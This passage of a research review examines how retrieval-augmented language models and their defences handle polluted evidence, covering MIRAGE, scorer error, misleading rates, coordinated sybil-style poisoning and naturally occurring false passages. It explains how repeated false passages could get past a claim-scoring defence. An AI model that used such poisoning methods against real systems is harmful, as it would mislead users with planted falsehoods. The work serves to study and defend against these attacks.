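Eletter and colleagues checked VeriScore's labels in two ways. Two people reviewed 150 labelled claims along with the evidence, and agreed with each other on 131 (87.33%). Their agreement shows that the task is reasonably well defined. The published figure doesn't show how often VeriScore was right, because it compares the annotators only with each other. Four language models, including GPT-5.5, also judged 600 claims spread evenly across the clean, mixed and polluted conditions, and on average agreed with VeriScore on 92.33% of them. Models can share the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

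*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found much larger errors. It measured the "false support rate", the share of unsupported claims that a scorer passes as supported. The rates below are for FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels.

| Scorer | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 50.3% |
| FACTSCORE | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with no search | 42.1% |
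| VeriFastScore | 36.3% |
| EAVer, the paper's own method | 35.9% |

On a second dataset, VeriScore accepted 55.5% of the claims labeled unsupported. Those labels seem to come from an earlier run of VeriScore. If so, much of the 55.5% reflects disagreement between two runs of the same method, perhaps because the search results or the underlying model had changed.

Errors of this kind would make pollution look less harmful than it is. If a scorer passes a share $f$ of unsupported claims and rejects a share $r$ of supported ones, an answer with true precision $p$ gets a measured precision of

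$$(1-r)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

A true drop of $\Delta p$ is then measured as a drop of only $(1-f-r)\,\Delta p$. If $f$ is 50% and $r$ is zero, a drop in precision from 90% to 30% would be measured as a drop from 95% to 65%.

The MIRAGE scorer probably does not pass half of all unsupported claims. If it did, an answer with $K$ claims could hardly score below 50%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 22.65% on fully polluted biographies. To score that low with such a lenient scorer, its answers would have needed fewer than six claims each when $K$ is 20. The stricter instructions are a more likely explanation for the low score. They may also make the scorer reject more true claims, but several models scored 80% or more with clean evidence, which suggests that this is not a severe problem.

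Splitting an answer into claims seems to cause relatively little trouble. In *VetScore* (2026), a scorer for long answers to veterinary questions, a manual check of 120 text segments found faults in 11. Most were minor, such as a slight change in meaning or an unclear pronoun, and they had little effect on the overall score. Occasionally the faults are more serious. Rajendhran and colleagues describe an answer that said unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that "navigating a rainforest" can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it as unsupported.

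Better search may not help much either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that when the evidence was easy to find, 56 of a fact-checking system's 62 errors on claims with known evidence occurred even though the system had all of that evidence. In a harder setting, only 20 errors occurred with all the evidence retrieved. The evidence was missing from the collection for 37 others, and the search failed to retrieve it for 28. VeriScore probably faces both problems, since evidence is easier to find for some claims, such as a famous person's birth date, than for others, such as an obscure committee's findings.

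Irrelevant facts can also raise an answer's score. A biography of Turing, for example, could gain supported claims by listing facts about Manchester. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers. It also found that changing the evidence source, the value of $K$ or the judge model affected the results more than any training method did. Differences of a few points between two defences in the MIRAGE tests therefore deserve little weight, but a fall of 45 points is too large to dismiss as scorer error.

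The time and computation needed for scoring limit how many repeat runs researchers can do. Rajendhran and colleagues estimate that VeriScore needs about 60 searches and model calls, taking around 100 seconds, to score a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Scoring a thousand answers one after another would take more than a day.

### What a lower score leaves out

Suppose a model scores 85% with clean passages and 40% with false ones. Different kinds of answer could produce the 40% score, the most obvious being one that copies the false claims. The answers below are invented, and $K$ is again 20.

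| What the model did | Claims counted | Supported | Planted errors repeated | Other unsupported claims | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the false passages | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% |
| Made different mistakes | 20 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 40% |
| Wrote a very short answer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Stated five facts and hedged on the rest | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

These behaviours call for different remedies. A model that copies planted errors needs a way to recognise or discount bad evidence. A model that makes errors that weren't planted may be confused by contradictions among the passages. A model that writes less has arguably responded well to evidence it can't trust, and its answer would be much safer for a user.

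Hedging is the hardest case to score. The last row assumes that the extractor ignores a sentence such as "Sources disagree about whether Turing was born in London or Manchester". It might instead extract "Some sources say Turing was born in Manchester" and find no support for it. The same honest sentence could therefore leave the model's precision unchanged or count as an error, depending on what the extractor takes from it.

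Precision and the number of supported claims would distinguish short answers from inaccurate ones, but they would not show whether an error was copied from the false passages or introduced by the model. Scoring that difference also requires the false claims in those passages.

### The misleading rate

In the *RAG-Stress* benchmark, Zhou and colleagues choose the wrong answer in advance so that they can measure copying directly. Each question has a correct answer, $a^*$, and a false one, $a^-$, called the foil. In one example, the correct answer is the video game *Tomb Raider* and the foil is *Uncharted*. The researchers take a passage that supports the correct answer and edit one assertion so that the passage supports the foil.

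They first ask each model the question without any documents. Let $B_M$ be the set of questions that model $M$ answers correctly at this stage. The misleading rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the foil after reading the edited evidence:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\left|\{q \in B_M : \text{the answer matches } a^-_q \text{ and not } a^*_q\}\right|}{|B_M|}.$$

An answer does not count as misled if the model got the question wrong from the start, if the answer is wrong in some other way, or if it mentions both the correct answer and the foil. In a separate check on two small models, the foil appeared in at most 0.3% of answers when the evidence was clean and in 50% to 65% when it was edited, so the edit was clearly responsible.

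The main experiment covers 15 systems. Seven are API models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four are search agents trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers turned off live search, so every system worked from fixed evidence. The questions come from three general collections (TriviaQA-RC, HotpotQA and SearchQA) and from medical exams in English and Chinese.

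Each system answered under two prompts. The "strict" prompt makes the documents the main source of truth and tells the model to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The "soft" prompt tells it to prefer its own knowledge when documents conflict with well-known facts. Zhou and colleagues also moved the sentence containing the answer to the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The misleading rates in the table are averages over the three positions.

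| Group | TriviaQA-RC: strict | TriviaQA-RC: soft | HotpotQA: strict | HotpotQA: soft | English medical: strict | English medical: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 21.9% | 9.8% | 25.5% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 25.3% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Even the strongest systems abandoned many correct answers. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.6 adopted the foil on 20.3% of the TriviaQA-RC questions it had answered correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 15.9%. Under the soft prompt, the rates were 8.3% and 5.9%. On the English medical exam, GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 questions correctly with no documents. When given one edited assertion and the strict prompt, it changed about 195 of those answers to the planted wrong one.

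The strict prompt increased copying, as its instructions would suggest, but it brought almost no benefit when the evidence was clean. On TriviaQA-RC, the average accuracy of each group changed by half a percentage point or less. In the separate check, genuine documents did not clearly correct a model's initial mistakes more often under the strict prompt. A developer who tells a model to trust its documents may therefore get more planted errors in its answers with little improvement in accuracy.

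The search agents adopted the foil most often, although on TriviaQA-RC they were slightly more accurate than the open models when the evidence was clean. A test on clean evidence alone would have made them look better. Training that rewards a model for using search results could plausibly make it rely on them too much. But the agents differ from the other systems in more than their training, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

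The position of the false sentence had a smaller effect. On TriviaQA-RC under the strict prompt, the average misleading rate was 37.0% with the false sentence at the end of the passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A follow-up on 300 questions with two models again found a higher rate at the end than in the middle under the strict prompt, by about 10 points, but no reliable difference between the beginning and the middle. GPT-5.6 was about equally vulnerable at all three positions on TriviaQA-RC.

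Two annotators independently reviewed each of 1,000 edited passages, 200 from each question set, and a third settled disagreements. They checked whether the passage supported the foil, kept the same relation between the facts, read fluently and no longer revealed the correct answer. Between 94% and 97% of edits met each criterion. Among the edits that met all four, the gap between the strict and soft prompts was slightly wider, at 12.8 points instead of 12.3, so faulty edits did not create it. People also checked the program that matches answers to the correct option or the foil. They agreed with it on 94.2% of 450 sampled outputs, and hedged answers caused seven of the 26 disagreements.

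A model's misleading rate can vary between experiments, however. Llama 3 8B's rate on TriviaQA-RC under the strict prompt was 38% in the main experiment and 64.5% in the separate check, which used different passages and a compressed version of the model. Comparisons between models are also imperfect because each model has its own set $B_M$. Mistral 7B answered only 541 of the English medical questions correctly with no documents. The exam is multiple choice, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model would abandon easily.

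The rate also leaves out every question the model could not answer on its own, which is where false passages may be most persuasive.

Above all, the answers are short. The prompt asks for a phrase or a single name, which leaves no room for a biography that misstates Turing's birthplace but correctly describes his work at Bletchley Park. In one check on six systems, Zhou and colleagues raised the output limit to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and the strict prompt still increased copying in all six. But a higher limit allows longer answers without requiring them, and this test did not isolate the effect of length.

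### Tracing planted errors through a long answer

To calculate a misleading rate for long answers, the tester would need to record the true version $t_j$ and the false version $f_j$ of every detail $j$ that an edit changed. The altered UN Charter passage has three such pairs, covering the date of signing, the place of signing and the date the Charter came into force.

The tester would then collect an answer without retrieval and note which true versions it includes. If $T_M$ is the set of details that model $M$ gets right in this way, one possible long-form misleading rate is

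$$\text{MR}_{\text{long}} = \frac{\left|\{j \in T_M : \text{the polluted answer states } f_j \text{ and not } t_j\}\right|}{|T_M|}.$$

Suppose a model with no passages correctly writes that delegates signed the Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, but doesn't mention when it came into force. After reading the altered passage, it writes that they signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1950. Of the two altered details it originally had right, the city and the year, it has adopted the false version of one, so its rate is 50%. VeriScore would probably count the sentence as one unsupported claim, without recording where the wrong year came from or that the model kept the right city.

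The remaining details need their own categories. The polluted answer might give the true version, both versions with a caveat, or some third version, or it might omit the detail. Omissions are hard to interpret because a biography leaves out most facts about a person even when the evidence is perfect. Generating several answers per question would show how often the model normally mentions a detail. The tester could also ask about the detail directly afterwards, though the model might respond differently to a short follow-up question than it would have in a paragraph.

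Fabricated details have no true version to compare them with. If a passage invents a Harlow Commission, the tester can only count how often the answer mentions it. Several passages might also give different false versions of the same fact, such as 1913 and 1921 for Turing's birth. The program would then have to check each claim against every false version.

Parts of this method already exist. Niu and colleagues sorted the claims in long answers using measures from a benchmark called RAGChecker. Two of them measure sensitivity to misleading but relevant evidence and to irrelevant evidence, and a third counts correct claims that come from the model's own knowledge instead of the passages. These measures show roughly where an answer's claims come from, but they don't trace a particular planted falsehood from a passage to a sentence in the answer.

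MIRAGE has most of the materials needed to measure how much of the fall in F1 consists of planted errors. Eletter and colleagues have the original of every edited passage and GPT-4o-mini's note on each error. A language model could turn these into lists of true and false versions and search the existing answers for both, once people had checked a sample of its matches.

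## Independent errors and coordinated falsehoods

If one passage says Turing was born in Manchester and nine others say London, Manchester looks like the mistake. Defences that compare passages with each other rely on this reasoning, which has two premises:

- True claims recur, because different sources describe the same facts.
- False claims disagree, because different sources make different mistakes.

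If both premises hold, a claim that several sources share is probably true. The second premise requires sources to make their mistakes independently. It fails when one source copies another, or when someone plants the same falsehood in several places. How well these defences appear to work therefore depends on how a benchmark creates its false passages.

### Why shared mistakes suggest copying

Database researchers worked on this problem before RAG existed. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, considered sources that each give one value for a fact, such as a person's employer. Suppose two sources are right with probabilities $A_1$ and $A_2$, and there are $n$ equally likely false values. If the sources are independent, the chance that both give the same false value is

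$$\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}.$$

If the second source copies a share $c$ of its values from the first, the chance becomes

$$c\,(1-A_1) + (1-c)\,\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}.$$

Two independent sources that are each 80% accurate, with ten possible false values, share a false value 0.4% of the time. If the second source instead copies 80% of its values from the first, they share a false value 16% of the time, about 40 times as often. Copying raises the chance of a shared true value much less, from 64% to 77%. A shared false value is therefore much better evidence of copying than a shared true value.

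Copying can also make a majority vote less accurate. In an example from the same paper, three sources list the employers of five researchers. A majority vote gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. After two more sources are added, both copied from the least accurate of the three, the vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

*Data Fusion* discounts copied votes, but finding the copiers requires knowing which values are false, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) had already described this circularity, and both papers handle it by estimating the copiers and the false values together over repeated rounds. This works best when the same sources overlap on many facts. A RAG system with 20 short passages about one question has far fewer shared mistakes to use for detecting copying.

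### Why separate edits rarely agree

In the MIRAGE protocol, GPT-4o-mini edits one passage at a time without seeing the others. Suppose two passages both give Turing's birthplace, and each edit replaces it with one of $m$ wrong cities at random. The two false passages then agree with probability $1/m$. If someone coordinated the edits, the passages would agree with probability 1.

The table shows the average number of other passages that agree with a given passage. It assumes a set of 20 passages that all originally gave the right birthplace, with $m = 20$.

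| Evidence set | Genuine passage | False passage, separate edits | False passage, coordinated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 9 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Fully polluted | None present | 0.95 | 19 |

When the edits are made separately, counting agreement easily identifies the genuine half of a mixed set, and a fully polluted set is full of contradictions. Coordinated edits leave the count tied in the mixed set and make the fully polluted set look perfectly consistent.

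Real edits are less random than this. GPT-4o-mini may produce some errors more often than others, such as Geneva for a court that sits in The Hague. If it produces false value $v$ with probability $p_v$, two edits of the same fact agree with probability $\sum_v p_v^2$, which is at least $1/m$. If half of all edits to the court's location gave Geneva, two of them would agree at least 25% of the time. But two edits may also change different facts, which makes agreement on a falsehood less likely. Eletter and colleagues do not report how often their edited passages share a false claim. Still, editing each passage separately tends to make the second premise true by construction, which favours any defence that relies on it.

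### How the MIRAGE defence works

The defence that Eletter and colleagues released with the protocol is one of these. It checks the retrieved passages before the model writes anything:

1. A program splits the passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It picks out pairs of claims from different sources that have enough words in common, and an NLI model labels up to 400 pairs per question. Each support or contradiction becomes a link, or edge, in a graph of claims.
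3. For up to eight claims, the program looks for counter-evidence by searching for the claim together with words such as "myth", "false" and "retraction".
4. It scores the claims and drops some of them.
5. A final test, called the gate, decides whether to trust what remains. If the gate passes, the model writes its answer from the surviving claims. If not, the program discards all the evidence and the model answers from its parametric knowledge.

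The score of a claim $c$ is

$$s(c) = \log(1+n(c)) + 0.5\,t(c) + 0.3\,r(c),$$

where $n(c)$ is the number of sources that support it, $t(c)$ is a trust rating for its website and $r(c)$ is the retrieval score of its passage. Wikipedia has a trust rating of 0.9, an ordinary .com site 0.5 and a forum 0.2. The first supporting source adds 0.69 to the score, while moving from the least to the most trusted kind of website adds only 0.35. Eletter and colleagues chose these weights so that agreement would count for more than reputation.

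In the toy example about Turing, the claims from Britannica and Wikipedia support each other and score 1.22 and 1.40. The Stanford encyclopedia's claim has no support and scores 0.64. The three false claims score between 0.32 and 0.34 because they come from websites with low ratings and each is a different falsehood. The defence keeps the three highest-scoring claims, all of which are true.

The gate requires that contradictions make up no more than 98% of the edges among the surviving claims, and that those claims come from at least two web domains.

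### What the defence achieves

The gate passed 87.2% of clean sets, 48.6% of mixed sets and none of the fully polluted ones. These are the average VeriScore F1@K scores with the defence in place:

| Model | No retrieval, ordinary prompt | Clean | Mixed | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 87.56 | 83.43 | 78.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 83.57 | 80.52 | 73.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.62 | 76.36 | 71.91 | 70.34 |
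| Mistral 7B | 69.73 | 84.09 | 74.87 | 72.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.75 | 78.45 | 74.96 | 71.44 |

On the mixed sets, every model scores 26 to 30 points higher than it does with vanilla RAG and 3 to 10 points higher than the no-retrieval baseline.

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that part of that second gain comes from the more cautious fallback prompt the model receives when the gate blocks the evidence. The gate blocked every fully polluted set, so the last column shows what each model scores with that prompt and no evidence, which is the fairer baseline for the mixed sets. Against that baseline, the gain from selecting evidence shrinks to between 1.6 points (Llama) and 6.8 points (GPT-5-mini).

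In a separate experiment, Eletter and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on fully polluted LongFact sets of 5 to 50 passages, and its scores ranged from 88.9 to 90.5. If the gate blocked all of these sets too, the model never saw the passages, so the 1.6-point spread is chance variation. Llama's gain is no larger than this spread.

The benefit of selection is clearest on Biography, where evidence matters most. GPT-4o-mini scores 61.87 there with the fallback prompt alone, 70.11 with the defence on mixed evidence, where half the passages are false, and 84.81 with the defence on clean evidence. The gain over the fallback prompt on mixed evidence is about a third of the gain on clean evidence.

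The next table compares the defence with three of the ten competing methods. All results use GPT-4o-mini and are averaged over the four question sets. Astute RAG has the model write down relevant information from its training, sorts this and the retrieved passages into groups that agree, and answers from the most reliable group. MADAM-RAG, by Wang and colleagues, gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate. RobustRAG processes passages separately and then combines the results.

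| Method | Mixed | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 83.43 | 78.00 |
| No retrieval | 75.88 | 75.88 |
| Astute RAG | 70.17 | 64.85 |
| MADAM-RAG | 61.89 | 39.65 |
| Vanilla RAG | 53.88 | 39.87 |
| RobustRAG | 49.82 | 29.21 |

Astute RAG has the highest average of the ten rivals in both conditions, but it trails MIRAGE by 13 points in each.

### What is the gate detecting?

Eletter and colleagues also removed parts of the defence one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini:

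| Part removed | Mixed | Fully polluted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 78.00 |
| Search for counter-evidence | 71.04 | 74.05 |
| Contradiction test | 70.11 | 74.18 |
| Source-diversity test | 71.31 | 57.31 |
| All trust tests | 69.61 | 47.65 |

On mixed evidence, removing any one part lowers the score by 12 to 13 points, to below the no-retrieval baseline. On fully polluted evidence, the requirement for two web domains accounts for most of the benefit.

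It is strange that no fully polluted set passed the gate, because 20 Google results almost always come from more than one website. In a sample of 30 questions, the defence kept an average of 41 claims from each fully polluted set. If the edited copies had kept their originals' web addresses, those claims should nearly always have met the two-domain requirement.

One possible explanation is that the copies lost their URLs. The defence reads a passage's domain from its URL and assigns the domain "unknown" if there isn't one. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites may not contain URLs. If the program stored them without the original URLs, every passage in a fully polluted set would have the domain "unknown", and the set would fail because it appeared to have a single source. The gate would then be detecting the editing rather than the falsehoods, and would reject accurate rewrites just as reliably.

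With the best gate settings for each of three NLI models, 99.5% to 100% of clean sets passed and at most 0.4% of polluted ones did. The separation was nearly complete and depended little on which model judged contradictions, which also suggests that something simpler than contradiction is responsible.

Other figures, however, are evidence against this. The ten unedited passages in a mixed set should supply at least two domains, but the gate blocked more than half of the mixed sets. Removing the contradiction test lowered the fully polluted score by almost 4 points, which shouldn't happen if the diversity test alone was blocking everything. Eletter and colleagues also count an average of 1,215 possible pairs of claims from different sources in fully polluted sets. Such pairs couldn't exist if all the domains were "unknown", unless "source" here means passage instead of website.

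The paper does not state whether edited passages keep their domains, and these figures don't settle the question. Until someone checks which domains the released code assigns to those passages, the 0% pass rate is weak evidence that the gate recognises false content.

The 98% limit on contradictions is very permissive. A graph with 50 or fewer edges passes if just one of them is supporting, since 49 contradictions out of 50 edges is exactly 98%. The NLI model compared an average of only 55 pairs per fully polluted set, and any pair it labeled neutral would not have produced an edge. The limit therefore mostly blocks sets in which no claim supports any other.

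The defence also drops surprisingly few claims. In the sample of 30 questions, it kept an average of 40.6 of the 50 claims in a mixed set. If half of the 50 came from edited passages, the defence kept at least 15 of those, even if every claim it dropped was from an edited passage. Many of those claims may be true, since an edit needn't change every sentence in a passage. But the good scores on mixed sets probably owe more to how the defence ranks claims than to what it removes. The prompt includes each claim's score and an instruction to prefer higher-scoring claims.

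### When the false passages agree

To see how coordination affects the ranking in the Turing example, suppose all three unreliable websites claim that Turing was born in Manchester in 1913. Each false claim now has two supporters, which add $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ to its score.

| Website | Claim | Score, separate falsehoods | Score, shared falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| historycomputing.blog | False | 0.34 | 1.44 |
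| ww2-archive.net | False | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| biographyfacts.org | False | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| en.wikipedia.org | True | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| britannica.com | True | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| plato.stanford.edu | True | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The top three claims are now all false. They pass the gate because they come from three domains and don't contradict each other. The prompt then presents them to the model as "verified claims". The search for counter-evidence might still catch the error, since many genuine pages give Turing's birthplace, but it would be less likely to help with an obscure botanist.

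Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that "coordinated misinformation repeated across sources may also appear trustworthy" and leave the problem to future work. This is a practical concern because networks of websites that repeat the same false claim already exist.

Asking several models for a second opinion doesn't help if they all read the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave uniformly poisoned evidence to models from three companies. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports a similar failure among agents reading a shared feed, which accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge with access to the original material.

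A source's reputation also offers little protection against repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, so the models could not rely on information from their training. Most models preferred claims from government bodies and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

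### Measuring the effect of coordinated passages

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested coordinated falsehoods directly, using questions with short answers. (A sybil attack is one in which a single party poses as many.) Six passages support the same false answer, and each response falls into one of four categories:

- **Gold:** the correct answer.
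- **Hijack:** the planted false answer.
- **Abstention:** no answer, such as "Unknown".
- **Drift:** some other wrong answer.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 72B answered 500 questions in each of two conditions. For each question, it received ten passages: six false ones, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. The six false passages were nearly identical in one condition and varied in wording in the other.

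| False passages | Gold | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varied wording made the model adopt the planted answer almost six times as often. The share of correct answers also rose slightly, so the wording mainly changed how the model failed.

A natural interpretation is that the model treated differently worded passages as independent confirmation. But six different passages also give the attacker six chances to write a persuasive one, while six copies give only one. If a single passage succeeds 4% of the time and the chances are independent, at least one of six succeeds with probability

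$$1 - 0.96^6 \approx 21.7\%.$$

That is almost exactly the observed rate, even though it assumes that apparent agreement has no effect. Testing each varied passage on its own would show how much agreement adds.

Lee and Kim ran a larger test with 2,982 questions, five models and two retrieval systems, in which the false passages competed with genuine ones in a search. Abstention and drift together made up 47% to 66% of responses. Lee and Kim point out that a benchmark reporting only accuracy and successful attacks would not distinguish abstention from drift, which matter differently to a user.

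The attack didn't cause most of these failures, though. With clean evidence, abstention and drift together made up 52% to 71% of responses, and that share fell under attack for every model. The scoring is also strict, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as drift. The attack had clearer effects on correct answers, which fell by 8.5 to 15.5 points, and planted answers, which rose by 13.5 to 20.9 points.

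The four categories are most useful for comparing models that look equally vulnerable. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B each gave the planted answer about 21% of the time when reading the fixed set of ten passages. Qwen declined to answer 36% of the questions and gave another wrong answer to 24%, while GPT-OSS declined 20% and gave another wrong answer to 41%. Some of this difference is an artefact, because GPT-OSS ran out of space on 14% to 23% of the questions and the evaluator counted its unfinished responses as drift.

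Lee and Kim also found that, with six of the ten passages false, models switched to the planted answer on 21% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly with clean evidence. This measure is similar to the misleading rate, except that the misleading rate starts from answers a model gives from memory.

The comparison between identical and varied passages used only one model and a fixed ratio of six false passages to two supporting ones. Nearly identical copies are also an extreme case. The results therefore don't show how much varied wording would matter if there were more genuine evidence, or how a coordinated falsehood would spread through a long answer.

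### Uneven numbers of true and false documents

RAMDocs, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, varies how many documents support each answer. Its 500 questions are ambiguous, so several answers can be right. For example, the correct answers to a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth are 1963, for the basketball player, and 1956, for the professor. A document that says 1998 gives a false answer.

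Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. The researchers add up to two documents in which a wrong name or value replaces the right one, and up to two that are irrelevant or low-quality. Questions average 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. To count as correct, a response must include every valid answer and none of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 32.6% of questions when it read all the documents together, and on 34.4% with MADAM-RAG.

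Uneven support can lower performance even when every document is accurate. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers and supported one answer with a single document. As the number of documents supporting the other answer rose from one to three, the standard method's performance fell by up to 8%. The researchers attribute the drop to models favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other.

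In the experiment with up to three documents supporting one false answer, each correct answer had only one document. The standard method's performance therefore fell 46% when the false answer had more documents behind it than any correct answer. Astute RAG, which groups documents that agree, also lost 46%. MADAM-RAG declined too but remained the best of the three, perhaps because each document had its own advocate in the debate. The experiment didn't test three documents with three different false answers, so it can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of more false documents.

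### Sometimes one false document is enough

Research on agents that write long reports suggests that repetition may matter less than these experiments imply. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 100 research tasks and added documents that supported a false conclusion. They counted an agent as misled only if its report endorsed the conclusion as its own.

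Across six combinations of software and model, no report endorsed the false conclusion when there were no false documents. With one false document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it. The share rose to 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, then fell slightly as more were added. The share rose more gradually for Google's Gemini Deep Research, from 27% with one false document to 54% with three, and additional documents again made little difference.

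These documents were much more elaborate than minimal edits. A language model wrote them from scratch, by default in the style of a research paper from a prestigious institution. Some relied on organisations or findings that don't exist, so other sources might not mention them, and a falsehood may be convincing without repetition if no other source contradicts it.

The false documents also had more effect when they arrived late: 40.5% of reports endorsed the conclusion when the documents arrived before the research began, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the final writing. A vanilla RAG system always faces the second situation, because it writes its answer straight after reading the passages.

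Coordination can still weaken a defence that counts supporters. A single false document has no supporters, so the MIRAGE defence would give it a low score. A second document making the same claim would add 0.69 to that score, the largest gain any one supporter can provide. Repetition could therefore get a falsehood past the defence even if it makes little difference to an unprotected model.

### Counting origins instead of passages

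A defence could reduce this risk by counting separate origins instead of separate passages. Niu and colleagues' ArbGraph, another defence that builds a graph of claims, moves towards this by merging claims that state the same fact in different words before it weighs the evidence. Ten paraphrases therefore don't automatically count as ten confirmations. But the merged claim still lists all its sources, and similar wording doesn't show whether those sources investigated the matter separately or copied from one another.

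*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tests how a system responds when labels show which records depend on the same source. The experiments split or merge the labeled groups while keeping the text the same, which isolates the effect of grouping. The open web has no such labels. A program could detect the link between two websites that attribute a claim to the same press release, but if neither named its source, the program would have to infer the link from shared mistakes, as in *Data Fusion*.

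The MIRAGE protocol would need only a small change to test defences against coordinated falsehoods. A tester could choose one false value for each fact, such as Manchester for Turing's birthplace, and use it in every edited passage that mentions the fact. A second version would change the same facts in the same passages but give each passage a different false value. Both versions should keep the original web addresses. The two would then contain equal numbers of false claims, so any difference in a defence's scores would show how much it relies on false passages disagreeing.

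## Whether results carry over to naturally occurring text

Even a benchmark with coordinated falsehoods would still consist of passages that a language model altered on request. Someone choosing a RAG system wants to know how it will handle false text that people wrote for reasons of their own. Test scores on edited passages answer that question only under certain conditions:

- Edited passages resemble real false passages in the features that affect models.
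- Models use both kinds of passage in the same way, so the harm measured on one is about the harm on the other.
- Systems that beat others on edited passages also beat them on real ones.

Not every use of a benchmark needs all of these. Suppose edited passages lower one system's score by 30 points and another's by 40, while naturally occurring false passages lower them by 3 and 4. The benchmark would exaggerate the harm tenfold but still rank the two systems correctly. To estimate how much damage pollution does, however, models must use edited and naturally occurring false passages in the same way.

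A few datasets use unaltered text from the web. None was designed to test all of these conditions, but together they provide some evidence on each.

### How found passages differ from synthetic ones

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, a set of 5,490 pairs, each made up of a claim and a web passage. The 1,329 claims come mostly from fact-checking sites in several countries. For each claim, the researchers took the summary from the original fact-check, then searched Google and Bing, ranked the paragraphs they found with a reranker, and kept the best text from up to four pages. Two crowd workers judged each passage. By their judgments, 1,760 passages refuted the claim and 909 supported it. Just over half left the claim open, with 2,730 containing too little information to settle it and 91 being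 irrelevant.

The paper compares DRUID with two synthetic datasets. CounterFact consists of single sentences built from a template, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". ConflictQA, the dataset by Xie and colleagues, includes longer passages written by ChatGPT.

| Feature | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Passages that leave the claim open | 0% | 0% | 51% |
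| Share of the claim's words found in the passage | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Passages with a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Passages that refer to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |

Found passages are longer, vaguer and less directly about the claim than synthetic ones. But neither synthetic dataset consists of minimal edits to web pages, so these differences don't apply directly to the MIRAGE protocol. Its false copies start out as Google results and can inherit their length, hedging and gaps. They probably lose variety of tone, because every copy has to sound neutral and encyclopedic. By contrast, the Reddit posts in RAGuard, the fact-checking test by Zeng and colleagues, often open with a question word such as "Why", "What" or "How". The difference in tone may be greater for benchmarks that start from Wikipedia. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), researchers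 commonly build robustness tests on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SQuAD, which all draw their passages from Wikipedia.

DRUID also provides little evidence about what false passages look like. Only 3.5% of its passages come from sites that a media-rating organisation lists as unreliable, although about a quarter come from sites the lists don't cover. Another 41% come from fact-checking pages, which are usually right. DRUID shows what a search returns for a disputed claim, and much of that is accurate text explaining why the claim is wrong, whereas a fully polluted MIRAGE set contains nothing similar.

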